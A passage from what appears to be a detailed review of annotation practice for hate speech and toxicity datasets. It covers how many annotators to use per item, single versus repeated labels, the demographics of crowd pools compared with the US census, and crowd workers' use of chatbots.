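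The small budgets for total variation also cover very few items. At 120 annotators per item, 1,000 labels cover eight toxicity comments. For the third question about job-related tweets, the best design was 240 people judging a single tweet. This can work in the simulation because model B is flawed in the same way on every item. A real classifier might handle slurs well but miss coded insults, and a test with eight comments might not include a coded insult. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations on newly collected data because, they say, collecting it was beyond their budget.

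### Why the metric matters

Suppose 60% of people find a post hateful, and one model predicts 60% while another predicts 90%. Both models correctly predict that a majority will find it hateful, so they score the same on accuracy, and asking more people would not separate them. A metric that compares shares can show that the first model is better, but only if the human share is measured well. The standard error of that share is 0.22 with five annotators and 0.05 with 100. With five, the observed share could easily be 80% or more, which would make the second model look better.

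Extra answers per item can even hide a difference in accuracy between models. In these simulations, the models answer each item K times. Suppose 80% of people call a comment toxic, model A does so 80% of the time and model B 71% of the time. With one answer each, model A matches a random person 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and model B about 63%. With 100 answers each, the most common answer is almost certain to be "toxic" for both models and for the people, so the difference disappears. *Forest vs Tree* gives the same explanation for why accuracy often worked best at K = 1. Extra answers would not hide the difference in this way for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same post, so the simulations are more relevant to chatbots and other models whose answers vary.

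Mean absolute error also benefits from more annotators per post because it counts noise in the human ratings as model error. If five people happen to rate one post too severely and the next too leniently, a perfect model appears too lenient on the first and too severe on the second. These errors do not cancel out because the metric counts both as distance. Adding posts makes the average distance more precise, but only adding annotators per post shrinks the part that comes from noisy ratings.

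Homan and colleagues also tried a metric that counts the posts on which model A comes closer to the human average than model B. They expected this metric to benefit more from additional items, because a small error in the human average often doesn't change which model is closer. In their simulations of real datasets, however, the metric usually worked best with many annotators per item, and it often needed a larger budget than mean absolute error.

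### When the same people label many items

Both studies treated every rating as if it came from a different person. But annotators label many posts, so a strict annotator affects the labels on all of the posts they rate. Twenty labels from one person contain less information about how people in general would judge the posts than twenty labels from different people. Ignoring this makes a test look more conclusive than it is.

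In their later study of annotator modelling, Pandita and colleagues addressed this by using actual ratings from three datasets that record who gave each rating. For the Stanford toxicity dataset, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, they compared two sampling procedures. The first drew ratings separately for each comment, ignoring who gave them. The second drew whole batches, then comments and raters within them, so a strict group of raters stayed strict throughout its batch.

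When the researchers randomly changed 30% of model B's answers, 500 labels were enough to detect a difference in accuracy with the first procedure, but the second took 2,500. They tested only certain budgets (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), so the increase could be anything from about twofold to tenfold. For mean absolute error, the budget rose from 500 to 1,000 labels and the best K from nine to 20.

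The best K for accuracy on the toxicity data was 1 under both procedures. On DICES-350, where every rater judged every conversation, it was 40. When the researchers kept track of the raters, the best K on DICES-350 was between 40 and 100 for every metric that reached significance. This may be partly because K is also the size of the pool when every rater judges every item, so K = 1 means that one person labels everything. But this cannot be the only reason, because the best K for accuracy was also 40 when the researchers ignored who had given each rating.

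The datasets may explain some of the difference. The toxicity dataset has only five ratings per comment, so a simulation that draws 40 has to reuse the same five, which adds little information. When Pandita and colleagues checked this by reducing DICES-350 to five raters, the results looked much like those for the toxicity data. A best K of 1 on the toxicity data is therefore weak evidence that one label per comment would be best if more raters were available.

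The recommendations also depend on how researchers build the simulation. For accuracy on DICES-350, *Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 labels were enough, with one per conversation, while the later study found that 5,000 were needed, with 40 per conversation. Developers can use these studies to judge whether a given metric needs more items or more labels per item, but the exact numbers vary too much to use in a labelling plan.

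### The case for one label per item

Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, given a large enough budget and some conditions on the errors. They treated the majority view of the whole crowd as correct, and compared labelling many posts once each with labelling fewer posts several times and taking the majority vote on each.

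For example, suppose one classifier is right on 85% of posts and another on 80%, and annotators are right 80% of the time, independently of the classifiers. The first classifier will match 71% of the labels (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2) and the second 68%, so label errors shrink the measured gap from five percentage points to three. If each label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, the labels are right 89.6% of the time and the gap grows to about four points, or 1.32 times as large. But spending the same money on single labels gives three times as many posts, which reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, so the larger sample helps more than the cleaner labels. Whatever the annotators' accuracy, a majority of three can never increase the gap by more than a factor of 1.5, which is still less than 1.73.

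This comparison is a rough argument. The full proof uses more exact estimates of how often the worse classifier would win by chance, and it applies to sufficiently large budgets. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found single labels consistently best.

They name several exceptions. Single labels are a poor choice if developers want to know a classifier's exact accuracy, since the better classifier in the example scores 71% when its true accuracy is 85%. Repeated labels can also be worthwhile when posts are expensive to obtain. The conclusion can fail if the annotators' errors favour the worse classifier, which could happen in hate speech labelling if that classifier learned from the same crowd's labels and makes the same mistakes. The proof covers only two categories, so it does not settle what to do with three, such as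 hate speech, other abuse and harmless posts.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion with real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three of them rated each translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short text segments. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study would keep the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. Rankings were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

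This is consistent with the results for mean absolute error, because Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score. When one translator is too harsh on one document and another is too lenient on the next, the errors partly cancel in the average. They would not have cancelled if the researchers had measured each system's distance from a human average.

The translation study also supports giving all systems' versions of the same document to the same rater. For English–German, this made rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations without restrictions. Developers who have people rate chatbot replies for hatefulness could similarly give one rater every chatbot's reply to the same prompt. Tests of classifiers on labelled posts already have this benefit, since every classifier is scored against the same labels.

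Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that other tasks may involve different amounts of disagreement. They compared only one and two ratings per translation, so the study does not show how 20 or 100 would perform. Its evidence is stronger for a trained pool applying detailed guidelines than for a large crowd giving personal opinions about hate.

### Labels for training a classifier

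Builders who want training data face a similar choice between collecting more labels for the same examples and labelling new ones, but the answer also depends on how a classifier learns. Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known labels, deliberately made some labels wrong and trained classifiers on them. On one dataset, when labels were right 60% of the time, collecting more labels for the same 100 examples produced a better classifier than labelling new ones. When labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to start from, labelling new examples was better. New examples help more when a classifier has little training data, while correcting labels helps more when they are very noisy.

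The number of labels each item needs also depends on how much the item costs to obtain. When obtaining an example cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Builders of hate speech datasets who download posts in bulk pay little for each post. But in projects such as GAHD, whose annotators spend time writing each sentence, a second label costs little compared with a new sentence.

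Builders can relabel selected examples instead of the whole dataset. Sheng and colleagues started with three labels per example and compared ways of choosing which to relabel. Spreading the extra labels evenly gave an average classifier accuracy of 73.7%. Choosing examples for which both the existing labels and a provisional classifier were uncertain raised it to 79.5%. Choosing the examples with the most divided labels worked badly in the long run, because it never relabelled examples on which every annotator had made the same mistake. If annotators are right 60% of the time and both labels are equally common, three matching labels still have a 23% chance of being wrong.

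Later work tends to favour collecting one label per item. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) found that classifiers are often more accurate when trained on more examples with one label each than on fewer examples with several. The advantage depends on the annotators' accuracy, the budget and how complex a pattern the classifier can learn. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) examined the same choice for crowdsourced data, and Dorner and Hardt cite its results as evidence that more examples are better than repeated labels when fine-tuning modern language models with realistic amounts of error.

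The TikTok researchers also used single labels for training and kept repeated labels for the test set. In the main round of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, they rotated 950 test comments through all 20 possible groups of three from their six annotators, so that no group's shared habits could dominate. By Dorner and Hardt's argument, labelling 2,850 test comments once each might have ranked the classifiers more reliably, although their proof concerns accuracy and the TikTok researchers used macro-F1. But the researchers also wanted to know which comments each classifier got wrong, which required trustworthy labels on individual comments.

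Giving each training comment only one label left the training data more exposed to individual annotators' thresholds for calling a comment hostile. One of the six annotators labelled 34 to 37% of comments as hostile to immigrants, compared with 16 to 29% for the others. That person labelled about 630 of the 3,800 training comments alone, so no one could outvote a label that came from a lower threshold.

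## Who is in the crowdsourced pools

Dataset builders often choose a crowd because they expect it to bring a range of views. The range they get depends on who joined the pool, how much each person labelled and who labelled each post. Even when a pool closely matches a country's population, most posts can each be labelled by three people from the same group.

### The pool, the labels and the single post

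Demographic tables usually count annotators rather than the labels each group supplied, which are what a classifier learns from. If some annotators work much more than others, as in HateXplain, the labels are less varied than the pool. A group's share of the labels can also differ from its share of the pool by design. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) collected six toxicity ratings per post from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers: two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black workers. Black workers made up 20% of the 173 participants but supplied about a third of the ratings.

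The next question is who labels each post. Suppose that a group makes up a share p of a large pool, and that builders assign K annotators to each post at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is:

chance of no member = (1 − p)^K

If a group makes up 13% of the pool, close to the share of Black people in the US population, the chance that none of a post's annotators belongs to it is 0.66 with three annotators (0.87³) and 0.50 with five. For a 95% chance of at least one member, builders need 22 annotators per post.

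| Group's share of the pool | Chance of no member, K = 3 | Chance of no member, K = 5 | K for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 13% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 299 |

Even when a member of the group labels a post, the other annotators can outvote them. At 13% of the pool, the group has a majority among three annotators on about 5% of posts, and among five annotators on about 2%. Adding annotators per post makes it more likely that someone from the group takes part, but less likely that the group decides the gold label. If only members of the group recognise an insult, it will nearly always be labelled harmless by majority vote, however diverse the pool is.

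One label is also weak evidence of what a group thinks, since the person who gave it may be unusual or careless. Each post needs 35 annotators for a 95% chance that at least two belong to the group. *Annotators with Attitudes* used quotas to guarantee two Black raters per post with only six ratings.

A diverse pool is still useful for averages over many posts. With 10,000 posts and three annotators each, the 13% group supplies about 3,900 labels. That is enough to compare its average judgement with everyone else's, even though about 6,600 posts have no label from the group. But if a trained pool of three people labels everything and none of them belongs to the group, none of the 10,000 posts has a label from it.

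### Crowds compared with the US census

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is one of the few large datasets whose builders published annotators' characteristics along with the labels, so researchers can check who is in the pool. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva et al., 2022) lists six types of characteristic with 40 subgroups. The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, so the US census is a natural comparison.

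Giorgi and colleagues counted 8,589 answers about race from 8,472 annotators, so some people chose more than one option. They published percentages of answers, 74% of which were "white". To estimate shares of people, the table below shows each count divided by 7,900, roughly the number of annotators who answered most of the other questions about themselves. The census column also counts people under every race they chose.

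| Group | Annotators | Estimated share of annotators | Share of US population, 2020 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,373 | 81% | 71% |
| Black | 791 | 10% | 14% |
| Latino | 560 | 7% | 19% |
| Asian | 552 | 7% | 7% |
| Native American | 154 | 2% | 3% |

Black people were somewhat underrepresented, and Latino people much more so. Part of the Latino gap may come from how the question was worded. The census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, while the corpus lists "Latinx" as one of the races, so some Latino annotators may have chosen only "white".

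The annotators were also younger and better educated than the US population. Seniors made up 5.5% of the pool, whereas people aged 65 and over were about 17% of the population in 2020. About half of the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with somewhat under 40% of Americans aged 25 and over. Women were 56% of the pool.

Annotators in this corpus labelled fairly similar numbers of posts (standard deviation 3.8), so the labels have roughly the same demographic make-up as the pool. The 791 Black annotators would have supplied about 12,700 labels. But apart from the reference comments that many people rated, posts have only about two labels each on average. With random assignment, about 81% of posts with two labels would have no Black annotator.

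The shortage is most severe for some of the groups that the posts attack. According to Giorgi and colleagues, Muslims account for 38% of the religious targets in the corpus and Jews for 21%, but the pool included only 56 Muslim and 128 Jewish annotators. If two annotators labelled a post about Muslims, the chance that at least one of them was Muslim would be about 1.4%. To raise that chance to 95%, the builders would have needed about 430 annotators per post.

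Other crowdsourced pools have similar imbalances. Arhin and colleagues report that 80% of the annotators of SBIC, a dataset of posts containing social bias, identified as white. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a study of how context changes the harm that offensive statements do, recruited workers in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. Its researchers sought a diverse group, and 40 of their 109 annotators identified as part of a minority. All three Mechanical Turk pools with published figures on political views leaned the same way.

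| Pool | People | Liberal | Conservative | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 8,472 | 54% | 26% | 56% |
| *Annotators with Attitudes* | 173 | 54% | 30% | 45% |
| *COBRA Frames* | 109 | 59% | 19% | 42% |

Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about two to one in the largest pool and three to one in the smallest, although US polls have long shown more conservatives than liberals. The quota for white conservatives probably raised their share in *Annotators with Attitudes*. The largest pool is no closer to the country's political balance than the pool of 173, because a larger sample from the same platform still reflects that platform's users.

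Researchers narrow the pool further with eligibility rules and tests. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, required workers to be adults in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. These rules screen out careless workers, but they also exclude anyone who uses the platform only occasionally. *COBRA Frames* tested 300 candidates and kept 109. Such a test is scored against answers the researchers consider correct, so it may also remove careful people who see offensiveness differently. This matters mainly in descriptive projects, which aim to record those differences.

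Outside the United States, where crowd workers come from depends heavily on the platform. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, describe most Mechanical Turk workers as coming from the United States and India, based on studies from 2010 and 2018. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, report that 48% of the crowd workers for a well-known dataset of English tweets by Founta and colleagues came from Venezuela, where most people do not speak English as a first language.

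All of these figures may poorly reflect the crowds that researchers recruit now. The three US pools in the table came from Mechanical Turk, which has since become less popular relative to Prolific and similar services.

### Whose judgements a dataset matches

Santy and colleagues measured whose judgements a dataset's labels resembled, rather than asking who had labelled it. They chose 300 posts from Dynahate, an English hate speech dataset, and put them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. There, 484 volunteers gave about 5,000 ratings. They then averaged each demographic group's ratings of each post and calculated how closely these averages correlated with the original labels. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

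| Group of volunteers | Ratings | Correlation with Dynahate labels |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,831 | 0.69 |
| Asian | 644 | 0.57 |
| Black | 287 | 0.56 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.43 |
| Native English speakers | 3,622 | 0.70 |
| Other native language | 1,020 | 0.46 |

The labels also matched the judgements of men (0.65) and women (0.63) about equally well. Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset aligns best with white, college-educated and younger people from English-speaking countries.

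Some of these differences may come from group size alone. White volunteers gave about six ratings per post, so their averages were fairly stable. Black volunteers gave fewer than one per post, so on many posts their average was one person's opinion. Noisy averages correlate less well with other ratings, even if the groups' underlying views are the same.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, about the level of agreement within the larger groups, and ratings fell on posts at random. Correlation is proportional to the square root of reliability, so a group with the same views as the white volunteers but only 287 ratings would have a correlation of about 0.55, almost exactly what the researchers found for Black volunteers. The gap between Black and white volunteers is therefore weak evidence that the labels favour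 white people's judgement.

Group size does not explain the other gaps so easily. The same calculation gives an expected correlation of about 0.54 for Latino volunteers, well above the observed 0.43. If non-native English speakers held the same views as native speakers, their expected correlation would be 0.62, but the observed one was 0.46. This is the most convincing difference in the table because non-native speakers gave over 1,000 ratings. It might reflect different views of hate speech or difficulty with English slang and irony.

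Correlations from very small groups are unreliable. The highest for any region of residence was 0.77, for West and South Asia, but it came from 21 ratings and was not statistically significant. The volunteers were also not representative of the world's population. Native English speakers supplied 78% of the ratings from those who gave their native language.

NLPositionality is sometimes relevant to arguments about crowds, but trained annotators, not a crowd, labelled Dynahate. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which introduced the dataset, describes 20 annotators whom the researchers recruited and trained, under the supervision of two experts in online hate. The researchers kept the pool small because of the cost of training and to protect annotators' welfare. According to NLPositionality, most of the 20 were white, female, British, aged 18 to 29 and native speakers of English. The correlations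 it reports are broadly what one would expect if labels resemble the judgement of the people who gave them. They therefore support checking who the annotators are in both trained pools and crowds, but they do not show that a crowd's labels would have matched the judgements of more groups.

### What dataset builders leave out

People outside the project cannot make even these comparisons for most hate speech datasets. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 78 of the 135 datasets had no information about annotators' demographics. The rest most often reported age (33 datasets), gender (33) and language (32). Ten gave some indication of income or occupation, seven included information on experience with the subject or with online abuse, six reported sexual orientation and three reported political leaning.

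Papers across language research report less about most of these characteristics. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major conferences and in one journal between 2018 and 2025. For 90.4% of tasks, the papers stated how annotators were recruited, but they mentioned training for only 18.7%. The table compares the study's demographic figures with those of Wang and colleagues.

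| Characteristic reported | Hate speech datasets | All annotation tasks, 2018–2021 | All annotation tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 24% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Education | 13% | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Location | 13% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political leaning | 2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Over the whole period, papers reported age for about 5.4% of tasks, gender for 6.2% and political leaning for 0.6%. The higher figures for education probably include many brief descriptions such as "graduate students in linguistics", because the audit counted field of study as well as level. Location here means country of residence in the audit and any geographical information in the hate speech survey. Papers in the audit gave annotators' country of origin even less often, for 2.9% of the later tasks.

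A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted this information from the papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested it on 72 tasks that people had already coded, where it agreed with the final human labels 80% of the time overall and 97% of the time on age and gender. None of the 72 tasks reported political leaning, so the model's ability to find it is untested. The researchers selected papers by searching for words such as "annotator" in titles and abstracts. Papers that emphasise annotation may describe it more fully, so the true reporting rates could be lower.

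They recommend reporting annotators' age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation when a task involves subjective judgements, but advise against collecting sensitive information that is unnecessary or could endanger annotators. In a hate speech dataset with three annotators, publishing one annotator's age, religion and sexual orientation could easily identify that person, whereas totals for 8,000 annotators would not.

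Published figures can also be incomplete. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers rewrite text to refer to different demographic groups, and asked them about themselves in an optional survey. Women supplied 28% of the annotations and men 25%, but 46% came from people who skipped the question about gender. The true share from women could therefore be anywhere from 28% to about 75%. These are shares of annotations rather than people, so they are more useful for judging the data but give little indication of how many women took part.

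Totals for a pool also don't show who labelled a particular post. That requires individual labels linked to each annotator's characteristics, as in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *Learning from the Worst* provides an annotator ID with each entry, so readers can at least tell whether the same person supplied several labels.

### Where posts and annotators come from

Wang and colleagues write that crowdsourcing does not always guarantee diversity, citing Tonneau and colleagues' study of language and geography. That study mainly measured where the people who wrote the posts live, rather than who labelled them. Tonneau and colleagues collected 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. For English, Arabic and Spanish, they worked out each user's country from the locations attached to tweets or given in profiles. The tweets in the English datasets came disproportionately from the United States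 and the United Kingdom, while countries such as India and Nigeria were underrepresented relative to their numbers of English speakers.

This does not show who labelled the tweets, since a crowd from 50 countries could label posts written entirely by Americans. Tonneau and colleagues checked whether datasets reported where both the posts and the annotators came from. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets did, and the two origins matched at least partly. None of the English datasets reported both. Most gave some information about the annotators' origin, but usually only the name of a crowdsourcing platform, which can have workers in many countries.

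Their findings therefore show that the origin of English-language annotators is largely unknown, not that crowds lack diversity. The Venezuelan example shows that a crowd can be heavily concentrated in one country, but it is only one dataset. Wang and colleagues' cautious wording is reasonable, although the demographic figures for Measuring Hate Speech support it more directly.

Annotators can misjudge posts by people from another country because the same word can have different meanings. Tonneau and colleagues cite a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a slur in the United Kingdom. A British annotator might mark a Pakistani user's harmless post as hateful, and a Pakistani annotator might miss the slur in a British user's post. To avoid such errors, dataset builders may prefer annotators from one country to a more varied international crowd.

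### Small pools matched to a country

Researchers can more easily match annotators to the country the tweets come from when the pool is small. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all from a single day in September 2022. Three annotators labelled every tweet in each set. The three for Kenya were all Kenyan citizens, the three for Nigeria were Nigerian, and the three for India were Indian, which is a closer match than the name of a crowdsourcing platform can establish.

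The same pools were narrow in other ways. All three annotators for Arabic were men aged 18 to 29, though they came from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. All three for German were men, and all three for Spanish were Mexican. Across the 12 sets, every annotator was between 18 and 39 and had a university degree.

Since the same three people labelled a whole set, these gaps affect every tweet in it. No woman helped decide whether any of the 20,000 German tweets was misogynistic. If three annotators per tweet had come from a crowd that was half women, only about 2,500 of the 20,000 tweets would have had no woman among their annotators.

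Matching annotators by nationality can also miss the characteristic that matters most for a particular kind of hate. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate speech in the Indian set. The published description gives the three Indian annotators' citizenship, age, gender and education, but not their religion. If all three were Hindu, the pool would include nobody from the group that many of the hateful tweets attacked.

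HateDay's annotators followed prescriptive guidelines and practised until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7, so their personal backgrounds should matter less than in a descriptive project. But guidelines cannot cover every local insult, which is a reason to match annotators to the country. It is also a reason to include women and members of religious minorities when labelling insults that target those groups.

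### Automated answers and false profiles

Demographic figures for a crowd are reliable only if workers are who they say they are and give their own answers. Workers on crowdsourcing platforms now have easy access to language models, and programs can complete surveys on their own.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for survey answers written with the help of a language model. Across surveys with 250 participants in total, the share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The gap between the platforms is very large, but the figures are not precise estimates for either one, because the sample was small and the researchers varied the surveys' length and rules.

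Fully automated respondents appear to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk seemed to come from bots, with very little evidence of AI agents on most other platforms. Phelim Bradley, chief executive of Prolific, puts the rate at 1% at most on platforms other than Mechanical Turk. The 16% is compatible with Xu and Malkin's 80%, because a person who asks a chatbot for help is not an automated respondent.

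The low rates are evidence of few AI agents only if the detection method catches capable ones. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, much like those of older scripted bots. But when researchers ran real AI agents through the same survey, Bradley writes, the agents scored as well as an average person or better on nearly every measure of quality, so ordinary quality checks would miss them. Bradley considers the threat mostly hypothetical for now. Prolific introduced new bot checks in February 2026 that Bradley describes as 100% accurate in internal testing, but the company has an interest in that result.

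The studies concern surveys, some with written answers, whereas labelling a post takes only a click, so workers may have less reason to use a chatbot for it. A worker who wants to finish hundreds of posts quickly could still automate the task. If workers do this, their labels become less varied than their profiles suggest. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found that the use of language models can make crowd workers' output more alike. If three workers of different ages, races and political views all pasted a tweet into the same chatbot, their labels would reflect something close to a single opinion.

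The more workers let a chatbot answer for them, the more often its answers would determine the gold label. If 10% of workers used the same model, at least two of three labels would come from it on about 3% of posts. If 80% did, that would happen on about 90% of posts. Agreement between workers would probably rise too, so dataset builders could mistake the problem for better data. Older datasets such as Measuring Hate Speech are safer in this respect because workers labelled them before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

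People can also give false information about themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* argues that dishonest or careless participants are a larger problem than automation. It criticises an earlier study for using Mechanical Turk data without basic checks and for assuming that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. A researcher interviewed by Retraction Watch likewise thought the problem was broader than chatbots and included coordinated fraud by people.

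A few careless answers can distort the figures for a small group. About 8,050 annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus answered the question about religion, which had nine options. If 2% of them had chosen at random, about 18 would have picked "Muslim", equal to about a third of the 56 annotators recorded as Muslim. The same number would make almost no difference to the figures for the 3,350 Christians. Identity checks such as Prolific's can confirm a person's name and age, but not their religion or political views. Dataset builders who recruit members of a rare group therefore have to rely largely on what workers say about themselves, and paying extra for that group gives others a reason to claim membership.

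## How far annotators' backgrounds change the labels

A diverse pool changes a dataset only if people from different backgrounds label the same posts differently. Several large studies found that they do on average, but most of the differences are small. Age, gender and race also do little to predict how a person will label a particular post. Annotators' attitudes towards the subject sometimes predict more, but they still leave most disagreement unexplained.

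### Average differences between groups

The largest of these studies used the Stanford toxicity dataset from 2021. Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States about themselves and estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with other traits held constant. Odds are the chance of flagging a comment divided by the chance of not flagging it. The last column below converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming a similar person in the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

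| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Comments flagged, if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
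| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Men and women did not differ significantly in their ratings, and neither did liberals and conservatives. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have seen others attacked may have become desensitised. However, participants answered the questions about past experiences after rating the comments, so the rating task may have influenced their answers.

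For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks and 1,484 annotators. Of these, 262 each rated the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black participants gave ratings 0.29 points higher on average than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

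Groups also differed on POPQUORN's other tasks. Black participants rated the same emails as more polite than other groups did, and people with graduate degrees did better on a reading test than people with only a high school education. The reading test had correct answers, so some differences between groups reflect accuracy rather than opinion.

Pei and Jurgens accounted for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. A representative sample of 262 Americans would include about 16 Asian people, the group they used for comparison. If annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average for 16 people has a standard error of 0.15, however many comments each person rates. The published standard error for the difference between Black and Asian annotators is only 0.045, because they treated 50 ratings from one person much like ratings from 50 people.

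In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings with a model that gives each annotator their own level of strictness. No annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. Their method tests a very large number of possible effects and shrinks small or uncertain ones towards zero, so it could easily miss a modest difference. The differences by race and age may be real, but 262 people are too few to establish them.

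This problem is less serious for the Stanford data, which include about 2,800 LGBTQ+ participants. Maurer and colleagues also reanalysed three subsets of those data. The only traits with a clear effect of their own in all three were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic. If being LGBTQ+ makes someone more likely to find a comment toxic, it probably also makes them more likely to want it removed. Including the removal question in the model can therefore hide the effect of an annotator's background, so this reanalysis is weak evidence against Kumar and colleagues' findings.

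### Posts about an annotator's own group

Background might matter more when a post concerns the annotator's own group. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, using three pools of US raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

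The table shows the control pool's odds of giving a more severe rating, relative to each other pool. A value below 1 means the control pool was less likely to give a more severe rating than the pool it is compared with.

| Rating | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
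| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19% toxic at an odds ratio of 0.96. Threats show the largest gap, but raters seldom disagreed about them. An ordinary crowd would include some African American and LGBTQ people, so it would differ from the two specialised pools slightly less than this control pool did.

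The raters had also passed a 50-question screening test, with explanations after wrong answers. This may have made the pools more alike, although Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous questions about the two groups out of the test.

Pools that differ little on average can differ more on individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from a specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. Some are due to chance, because each average comes from only five ratings. If ratings of a disputed comment have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more on over a tenth of such comments. Comparing two random groups from the same pool would show how much of the 12% reflects annotators' identities.

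Of the comments with these large differences, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 50% of those where the pools' averages were identical. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using specialised pools. But two thirds of all comments in the dataset mentioned one of the identities, so the comments with large differences were only slightly more likely than average to do so.

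The Measuring Hate Speech corpus covers many more groups. Giorgi and colleagues took posts about a group and compared labels from annotators who belonged to it with labels from those who did not. They calculated how often the labels differed (prevalence) and how one-sided the differences were (intensity). If 30 of 100 comparisons differ, and the group's members give the more severe label in 18 and the less severe label in 12, the prevalence is 0.30 and the intensity is (18 − 12) / 30 = 0.2.

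Members and non-members differed significantly for 16 of the 29 groups, with members seeing more hate in ten cases and less in six. Intensity was at most 0.25 in most cases, so the disagreements split no more unevenly than about 62 to 38. Differences were larger for some combinations of annotator and target. Transgender women, for example, were much more likely than other annotators to see hate in posts about gay, lesbian or bisexual people. Giorgi and colleagues used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1), and their tests did not account for one person giving several labels.

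Maurer and colleagues reanalysed part of this corpus and also found that no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own, but age and political views did in combination. Older annotators gave lower hate ratings than younger ones among conservatives and higher ratings among liberals, so averaging across political views would hide both patterns.

The reanalysis also found an apparent effect of religion that came from how the posts had been assigned. Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to posts with misspellings, slang or non-Latin characters. By chance, more of them had received such posts, and they tended to rate those posts as not hateful. Subsetting can produce false patterns like this when a group is small.

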